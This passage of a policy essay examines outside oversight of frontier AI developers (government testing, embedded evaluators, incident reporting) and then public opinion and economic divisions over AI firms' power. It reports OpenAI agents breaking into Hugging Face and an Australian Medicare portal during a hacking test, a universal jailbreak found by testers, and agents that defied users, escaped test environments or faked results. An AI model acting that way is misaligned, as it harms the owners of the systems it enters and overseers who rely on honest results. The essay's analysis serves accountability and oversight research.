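| Incidents | Knowing whether safeguards work | The developer, if it noticed, and sometimes the victim |

The European Commission has had the power to demand much of this since August 2026. American and British officials mostly have to ask.

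Even an accurate public summary is a poor substitute for the original. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the speedup AI had brought to its research at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it gave a best estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would have thought a doubling was further off than Anthropic did.

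### What government testers can do

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Both test frontier models before release, but no law lets either demand access to a model. Developers give them early access by agreement and can stop at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic first made such agreements with the American body in August 2024.

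These tests have found problems. When AISI examined the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting a model to answer almost any forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had brought in confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. A regulator with the power to block a release could have insisted on a second test.

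The institutes are also small. AISI began with £100 million (about $125 million), and Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average. In 2025 AISI had over 100 technical staff and CAISI had a few dozen people at most. According to Hyperdimensional, CAISI's staff were reportedly not free to talk to other government agencies during the crisis over new models in June 2026.

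More staff would not solve every problem, because the science of testing is weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Testers who see only a finished model for a few weeks are therefore likely to miss some of what its developer could learn by watching it at work. Incidents inside the companies can reveal some of what testers miss, if outsiders hear about them.

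### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July, ten days after the main attack, that its models were responsible.

OpenAI says its security team had noticed the unusual activity, but the company was slow to connect it with the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. A victim with a weaker security team might not have noticed the agents at all.

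OpenAI had earlier chances to act. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that, by the company's own account, the behaviour behind the attack emerged in its research environment more than two months before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. The public knows this because OpenAI, to its credit, published a long technical report in August, but no outsider has confirmed the report's account of what OpenAI knew and when.

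Outsiders did investigate the attack itself. OpenAI invited two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, to work on its premises. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days there, read about 1,300 unredacted records of what agents had done and thought, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but they could tell readers when it had removed something important.

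The investigation was originally planned for only two days. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data, and the investigators substantially revised their findings each time. OpenAI was generous to do this, but the quality of the investigation therefore depended on its goodwill.

The investigators agreed with OpenAI on a narrow scope of seven questions, mostly about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well the company responded. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes how short the period was. An investigation limited to that week could explain how the agents attacked, but not why nobody at OpenAI had stopped them since May.

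The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to do most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model lied to them, but could not rule this out. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. At that price, the American institute's entire first $10 million would have paid for 25 such investigations.

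### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents had also got into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) gives the dates. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox. Days later it published a list of incidents that left this one out. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the case public. OpenAI has since apologised.

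The notice therefore came at least ten weeks after the intrusion, and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI learned of it. In the Hugging Face case OpenAI went public within days, but the victim had already announced the attack. OpenAI did badly in the Medicare case, which is the better test of voluntary disclosure because Australia did not know about the intrusion and OpenAI could choose when to tell it.

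A legal duty to report might not have helped. California's law gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, but it mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the reports go to a Californian office. An intrusion that harmed nobody physically might not count, and the law would not require OpenAI to tell Australia.

A company also cannot report what it has not noticed. Görgen writes that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found those intrusions before OpenAI did.

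Nobody keeps a complete public count of such incidents. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from the major developers defied their users, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November California sued OpenAI alone over what it says are 80 incidents. No court has tested that claim yet, and the two lists use different definitions.

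### What Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators see

Embedded evaluators could learn about an incident while a company was still dealing with it. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic and give them access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Outsiders had seen internal models before then. In February and March, METR tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR (2026) worked under tighter conditions when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. Evaluators could still be critical, as when METR (2026) judged in May that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

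The September promises led to hard bargaining. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two unnamed people, reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it removes only confidential information.

Ten days later, six METR employees had started work at Anthropic. The company gave them laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk team, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI named four evaluators in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. The terms of four of the arrangements differ a good deal:

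| Company and evaluator | Task | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can remove only narrow categories, such as customer data |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Narrow reviews of biological risks | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models secretly work against their developer | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
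| OpenAI and Transluce | A six-week review of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Findings, but none about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, and that METR can publicly object to a removal.

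OpenAI's pilots are much more limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. Only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

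Apollo also may not publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can prove it independently. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may at least say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. He welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators but observes that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

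Six people could not read everything, even with unlimited access. If a model does 10,000 tasks inside a company and misbehaves in five of them, evaluators who read 300 tasks at random have about a 14 percent chance of seeing any of the five. For a 90 percent chance, they would have to read about 3,700. In practice, they will search with AI or start from cases that the company's monitoring has flagged, so they also need to test the monitoring. One METR employee and one from Redwood tested the monitoring at OpenAI for three weeks and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

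### When the evaluator sees the evidence and the public does not

In a separate project begun before the embedded programme, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

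METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bears directly on Cotra's fear that a leading company could pull away from everyone else. Outsiders could hardly have estimated the acceleration without access. But readers have to take much of the assessment on trust because, as METR discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up.

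McCandlish's reason justifies keeping the details from competitors, but not from a regulator. Tax inspectors and bank examiners routinely read trade secrets and are barred from disclosing them. If officials could see the same evidence, they could check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public. The evidence would still need protection, since attackers target evaluators too. METR has reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

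### Who pays, chooses and dismisses the evaluator

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies, although they give it free access and computing, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It secured about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, seven times the American institute's first budget. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other large commercial dealings with the company they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Goodfire may have a different conflict of interest, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

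The companies' power to choose their evaluators matters more here than money. Anthropic and OpenAI select their evaluators and agree on the scope with them. No law requires either company to give evaluators access, so it can decline to renew an arrangement when it ends. Even an evaluator that depends on no company for income can lose the access it needs for its work. That gives even METR a reason to avoid conflict with the companies, although its published criticism suggests that the pressure has not silenced it.

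### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's arrival, and the company compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it admits that the comparison is imperfect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also placed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and moves them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. Banks and nuclear plants pay for their supervision through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose their inspectors, dismiss them or withhold the fee when they dislike a finding. Their regulators can also impose penalties and stop dangerous operations, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

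Even these powers have not always been enough. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The resident inspectors had access in 2000 to a report with photographs of rusty deposits on the lid, but did not pursue it. In autumn 2001 the Commission's staff wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but they let it run until mid-February. The Commission's inspector general later concluded that they did so largely to spare the owner the cost.

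Employees of the bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may never have asked for. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had examiners inside the bank. By January 2010 they knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices, and they raised the matter with a senior executive. The agency's own review in 2017 found no sign that the examiners had then investigated the causes. The agency did not fine the bank until September 2016.

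The inspectors in both cases had seen signs of the problem and had a public authority behind them, but did not press hard enough. An AI evaluator with equally good access but no public authority behind it would find it even harder to press a company. Davis-Besse also shows that a public inspector can be too lenient with a company that does not pay it directly.

### Making evaluators less dependent on the firms

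Public money would free evaluators from having to please the companies, and a levy would work much like the nuclear and banking fees. Charging five developers $20 million each would raise $100 million a year, ten times the American institute's first budget. But evaluators would depend on the government, which in 2026 fired CAISI's director within days. A fund with a fixed budget and a board that ministers could not easily remove would protect them better.

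A public body could also assign evaluators at random. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59 percent actually did. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

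This is strong evidence that the usual arrangement corrupts audits, but weaker evidence that random assignment alone would help, because the researchers changed several things at once. Smokestack emissions are also much easier to measure than a model's intentions. And AI has few qualified evaluators. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring an evaluator from working inside two of them at once, to protect their secrets. With four evaluators and five developers, that rule would leave one developer without an evaluator. Repeat checks would be easier to introduce now, since a second evaluator could redo a sample of the first one's work.

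Whistleblowers matter because they know where to look, as at Wells Fargo. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The dismissals may make other employees hesitate to tell evaluators about problems, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

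California's law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with responsibility inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators among the recipients. Legislators could extend the protection to conversations with any evaluator the company has given access, since those evaluators have already promised to keep its secrets.

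Mandatory incident reports would have the widest reach, because they need no resident inspector. But the reporting deadline usually runs from the day a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly has less to report and looks safer. A regulator could counter this by treating an incident that a victim or researcher finds first as evidence of poor monitoring and penalizing the company for it.

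Someone must also decide what counts as an incident. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning an industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would define how companies report incidents. The companies know the systems best, but OpenAI left the Medicare intrusion off its own list. The law could count any unauthorised access to someone else's system as an incident, whether or not it did damage, and require the company to tell the system's owner as well as its home regulator. Under that rule, Australia would have heard about the Medicare intrusion in August.

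## Social and political divisions over the power of AI firms

The Australians whose health portal OpenAI's agents entered had no say in how the company ran its tests, and few of them will share in its profits. Concentrating power in AI firms could divide society in the same way. Owners and some workers would gain while other people were left worse off, a few executives would have far more political access than anyone else, and citizens would depend on services they could not influence.

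### How concentration could divide a society

Suppose an employer pays someone $40,000 a year for a job that an AI system could do, and running the system costs its developer $10,000 a year. If several developers compete, the price falls towards $10,000, and the employer or its customers gain most of the other $30,000. A single developer could charge $38,000 and keep $28,000 of the gain, but the worker loses the job in either case.

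In this example, concentration changes who gains from automation more than who loses. It may even save some jobs, because an employer who pays a worker $35,000 would not pay the monopolist $38,000 for the same work. But the monopolist's profit goes to its shareholders, and the Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of American households own more than four-fifths of the shares that households hold. Some workers also gain, such as AI researchers and the electricians who wire data centres.

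Political access is already unequal. According to Görgen, Amodei dined alone with Trump on a Sunday in late September 2026, and the next day he took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader, John Thune. That Tuesday, about 20 executives and investors had lunch at the White House, where some of them signed the Accord. If the industry consisted of fifty equal developers, the head of one would be unlikely to get such a dinner, though a trade association might. Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 05.12.2026* (2026), which reports an April survey, lists technology and AI companies, oil and gas companies, and Wall Street as the industries that voters think influence Trump most.

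Evidence that the public depends on AI firms is harder to find. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can influence an organisation by leaving it ("exit") or complaining to it ("voice"). Customers of a monopoly cannot exit and rarely have much voice. But *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of American adults never use a chatbot, and about seven in ten of those thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Forty-four percent of adults used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Google's Gemini, so people who dislike one product can usually switch.

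People have less choice when someone else adopts AI for them. In the same survey, 38 percent of employed adults used chatbots for work, some presumably because their employer expected it, and six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. Citizens would be trapped if, for example, a benefits office could not work without one supplier, but that kind of dependence is still mostly a forecast.

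### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Three surveys of randomly recruited panels give the best picture of American opinion. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults in February.

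| View | Survey | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | Annenberg | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | Pew | 67% | 74% | 61% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew | About 60% | 65% | 53% |
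| Opposed to new data centres in their area | Annenberg | 61% | 69% | 54% |

Majorities in both parties hold each of these views, so the parties differ mainly in degree. Citizens are further apart from their government than the parties are from each other. Two-thirds of adults want more regulation, and about as many doubt that the government could regulate well. Only 31 percent approve of how Trump handles AI, while 67 percent disapprove, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In Labow's figures, 23 percent trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trust the Republicans more, and 39 percent trust neither.

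The party gap in confidence that the government can regulate AI probably has more to do with who is president than with the firms. In 2024, under Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and about 54 percent of Democrats doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively. By 2026, the share had fallen to 61 percent among Republicans and risen to 74 percent among Democrats. A party gap also opened in views of the companies. Pew found no meaningful party difference in 2024, and Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. This division would probably exist even in an industry of many small firms if their leaders were as friendly with the president.

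In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 percent of adults said AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use to "give themselves more power". But 71 percent also thought the companies wanted scientific and medical advances, so many people evidently believe both. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports that seven in ten hold this view. The Little Tech Association, which represents smaller technology companies, paid for that survey and has an interest in the answer, so the CBS result is better evidence.

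Distrust of the companies does not always mean that people want someone else in charge. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* reports a May poll of 1,002 registered voters in which 54 percent gave the technology industry "a great deal" of responsibility for dealing with AI regulation and 51 percent gave the federal government the same. An earlier poll, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, asked voters to choose a single overseer, and 28 percent picked the industry, 26 percent the states, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president.

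The results depend heavily on which answers a poll offers. Annenberg offered only the federal government and the states, and 52 percent chose the federal government. A politician could use either result to claim public support. Voters want more caution, but the polls do not show that they agree on who should enforce it.

### Dislike of AI or dislike of concentrated power

People might distrust AI itself or the few people who control it. Talking Points Memo's *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* raises the possibility that much of the opposition to AI is "anti-oligarchic sentiment". The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who describes a populism that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted".

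An experiment could separate the two motives by describing different products and owners to randomly chosen groups. The table gives invented figures for the share of each group that wants strict rules.

| Product | One dominant company | Twenty competing companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 80% | 70% |
| Ordinary office software | 60% | 50% |

In this example, AI adds 20 points regardless of who owns it, and concentration adds 10 points whether the product is AI or office software. If concentration added more for AI, people would fear concentrated AI in particular.

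In an experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would regulate, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. Their preference for government over company control was about a quarter as large.

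Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who considered AI risky were more likely to support regulation, while trust in technology firms made no significant difference. This suggests that fear of the technology matters more than distrust of its owners. But the proposals did not vary the number or size of the companies, so the experiment could not measure dislike of concentration, which might lead someone to accept self-regulation by fifty firms but not by three.

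*Conditional Values* (2026) also cites earlier work by Schepman and Rodway that links negative attitudes to AI with distrust of corporations. The findings are compatible, because a person who distrusts both corporations and governments may dislike AI without wanting a government to regulate it.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, and a control group read none. All three statements slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, including breaking them up, even though the optimistic one promised new jobs and higher productivity.

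This fits the idea that talk of AI reminds people of the companies behind it. But the effect was on the edge of statistical significance, and the statements also raised support for redistribution and education, so reading about AI may have made people more supportive of government action in general. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, assigns videos and information about capital separately, which should make their effects easier to tell apart.

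Battiston and colleagues also found that 45 percent of their control group were willing to sign a petition about AI. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement reduced willingness by about 3 percentage points, and only about 3 percent of all participants went on to sign. The researchers think this difficulty in building a movement helps explain why parties had avoided the subject. Their data predate AI committees' heavy spending on the 2026 elections, so politicians may have less reason to avoid it now.

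An argument about power may unite voters who disagree over other arguments about AI. In *UK Compass*, a British study of political messages, "reining in billionaire tech power" was the only frame tested that appealed to both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform party. This is useful to campaigners, but voters can like a slogan without being willing to give anything up for it.

### Splits within the American parties

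The split among Republicans in Congress may decide whether any strong federal law passes. Trump opposes binding rules, but the Republican senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have pushed for action. The podcast host Rob Wiblin expects Democrats to hold 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. With those numbers, a bill backed by every Democrat would need 4 Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto.

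Republican voters are closer to these senators than to Trump on AI regulation. In the May Fox poll, 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public above promoting innovation, compared with 83 percent of Democrats. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even when told that China might take the lead.

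But many of these voters also trust the president. In a January Fox News survey, *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?*, 57 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, compared with 36 percent of all voters. They may want rules and still accept Trump's judgement that none are needed. A poll about AI in general cannot show how they would react if he vetoed a particular bill.

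Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that Republicans are also split over whether companies or governments are more dangerous, while very conservative voters consider big government the greater threat by 11 points. This argument on the American right is older than AI firms, and breaking up the firms would not end it.

Democratic voters agree with one another more than their politicians do. In December 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress published a poll of 2,257 likely voters, described in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI*. In the poll, 81 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. Among Democrats, 56 percent wanted their congressional leaders to fight a ban on state AI laws, but Hakeem Jeffries, the party's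 House leader, had not taken a position. Demand Progress was campaigning against the ban, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

Democratic politicians differ most over remedies. Trahan wants to supervise the largest developers, Casar wants to ban superintelligent systems, and Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, wants the public to own half of each of the largest companies. Newsom vetoed California's first AI safety bill and signed a weaker one. The argument over safety would remain even if the industry had more firms, but the argument over ownership depends on concentration, since hardly anyone would propose a public stake in each of a hundred small developers.

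### Workers and owners

Young workers may be the first to lose from AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for millions of American workers, to compare occupations that AI could affect heavily, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

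The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace work rather than to assist with it, which supports the view that AI caused them. But heavy hiring by technology companies during the pandemic and the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 could also explain the declines. The economists found a similar pattern after excluding technology firms, so these explanations probably do not account for the whole decline.

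Other researchers found that AI had little effect on the workforce as a whole. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than during earlier waves of technology, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT's release. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours.

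These findings do not necessarily contradict the Stanford study. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8 percent of the workforce and a quarter of them are in highly exposed occupations. A 13 percent fall in employment among that quarter would be a serious loss for the people affected, but it would reduce total employment by only about a quarter of a percent, which could easily go unnoticed in national figures.

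The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, counted about 12,700 jobs lost to AI and 119,900 created by AI data centres (Washington Times, 2026). Counts of layoffs leave out people who were never hired, and young workers would lose out mainly in this way. Many data-centre jobs also end when the building is finished. Even if the totals are right, the new jobs don't help people who lack the skills for them or live elsewhere, such as an unemployed programmer when an electrician is hired in another state.

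More people expect AI to harm employment than fear for their own jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58 percent expected AI to affect jobs negatively over ten years. In its spring survey, 29 percent worried about losing their job or some of their hours. Since 30 percent of respondents were not working, that is about 41 percent of those working.

Opinion does not divide neatly between rich and poor. The December Fox poll found that 44 percent of voters expected AI to increase income inequality and 20 percent expected it to reduce it. Among voters with incomes of $50,000 or more, 49 percent expected an increase, compared with 37 percent of poorer voters. Lundgren and Tallberg found that elites, meaning people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, put less weight on safety than everyone else but more strongly preferred government control to company control.

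Labour's share of income, the part of a country's output that goes to workers rather than owners, is a more direct measure of the division. It had been falling in the United States long before ChatGPT was released. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found that it fell most in industries where sales became more concentrated. It fell mainly because business moved to large firms that paid out less of their income in wages.

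Suppose one firm pays 70 percent of its income to workers and another pays 40 percent. If each earns half the industry's income, workers get 55 percent of it. If the second firm's share grows to 80 percent, workers get 46 percent, although neither firm has cut anyone's pay. Leading AI firms could lower labour's share in this way because they earn a great deal per employee. But the study covers the decades before generative AI, and superstar firms may grow because they are more productive rather than because they have market power. The claim that concentration in AI will lower labour's share is therefore a forecast, though one with good precedents.

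### Places that host data centres

Opposition to data centres grew faster than any other concern Annenberg tracked. Between its spring and summer surveys, the share of adults opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent, with increases among both Democrats (57 to 69 percent) and Republicans (39 to 54 percent). The researchers interviewed most respondents in both surveys, so the change was not due to a different mix of respondents.

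Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country did not rise. People can therefore turn against data centres without becoming more hostile to AI. Electricity bills are one likely reason for opposition to data centres. In the spring, 38 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs and 14 percent expected a positive one. If a utility spends $1 billion on new lines for data centres and recovers it from 2 million households over ten years, each household pays $50 a year, while the gains from AI go mostly to people elsewhere.

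Local opposition can slow AI companies down. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. Even Texas, which had courted the industry, changed course. An August article by Andrew Pantazi, reposted in the forum thread *AI Crisis of Trust*, reports that Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, told regulators in June to make data centres pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure they need. In August he ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the state's grid, to be completed before regulators could let them proceed. He said the companies had "dug their own grave" by failing to win local support.

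The Texas pause shows that a state government can delay very rich firms by controlling something they need. The division over data centres does not depend on how concentrated the industry is, because neighbours object to noise, water use and higher bills whoever owns the building, and twenty competing developers might need more data centres than four. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) notes that progressives and Trump supporters have joined the same local campaigns, and predicts that these could grow into a national movement that divides Trump's coalition. A successful campaign may just move the data centre to a town with less influence.

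### Inside the industry

The people who build frontier models do not all support their companies' pace. In July 2026, industry employees issued an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei gave an essay nearly the same title two months later. Görgen, citing the *New York Times*, writes that OpenAI employees had warned managers months before the Hugging Face attack that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during testing. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

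An open letter is a poor measure of how many employees agree with it or why. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and one signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". Many signed to get the attention of regulators, developers or the public. Employees who sign a letter about their own industry take a greater risk than outside professors do, so their signatures are stronger evidence of concern. But fear of dismissal could also keep others who agree from signing.

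Employees have some power because they are hard to replace. Leading the Future had already lost a large donation from Brockman because employees objected. Wiblin thinks the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone, did as much as the Hugging Face attack to build support for action in Congress. Concentration in the industry probably makes dissent rarer and riskier, since a dissenting researcher has fewer other employers to turn to.

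The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as staff, have asked for limits, so the division is not simply between staff and management. Some industry veterans are uneasy about those leaders' power. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told *The Economist* that history would be "stunned" by how much power Altman, Amodei and Musk have, according to Business Today. He wants governments to reassert their authority over the companies.

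### Countries with and without leading firms

A country that buys AI but doesn't develop it can still benefit. If its businesses pay foreign developers $2 billion a year and save $5 billion, the country is $3 billion better off. But the developers' profits, most of the tax on those profits and the best-paid jobs go to the developers' home state. If the developers raised the annual bill to $4 billion, the buying country would keep only $1 billion and would have little power to object, since it has less leverage over the developers than their home state does.

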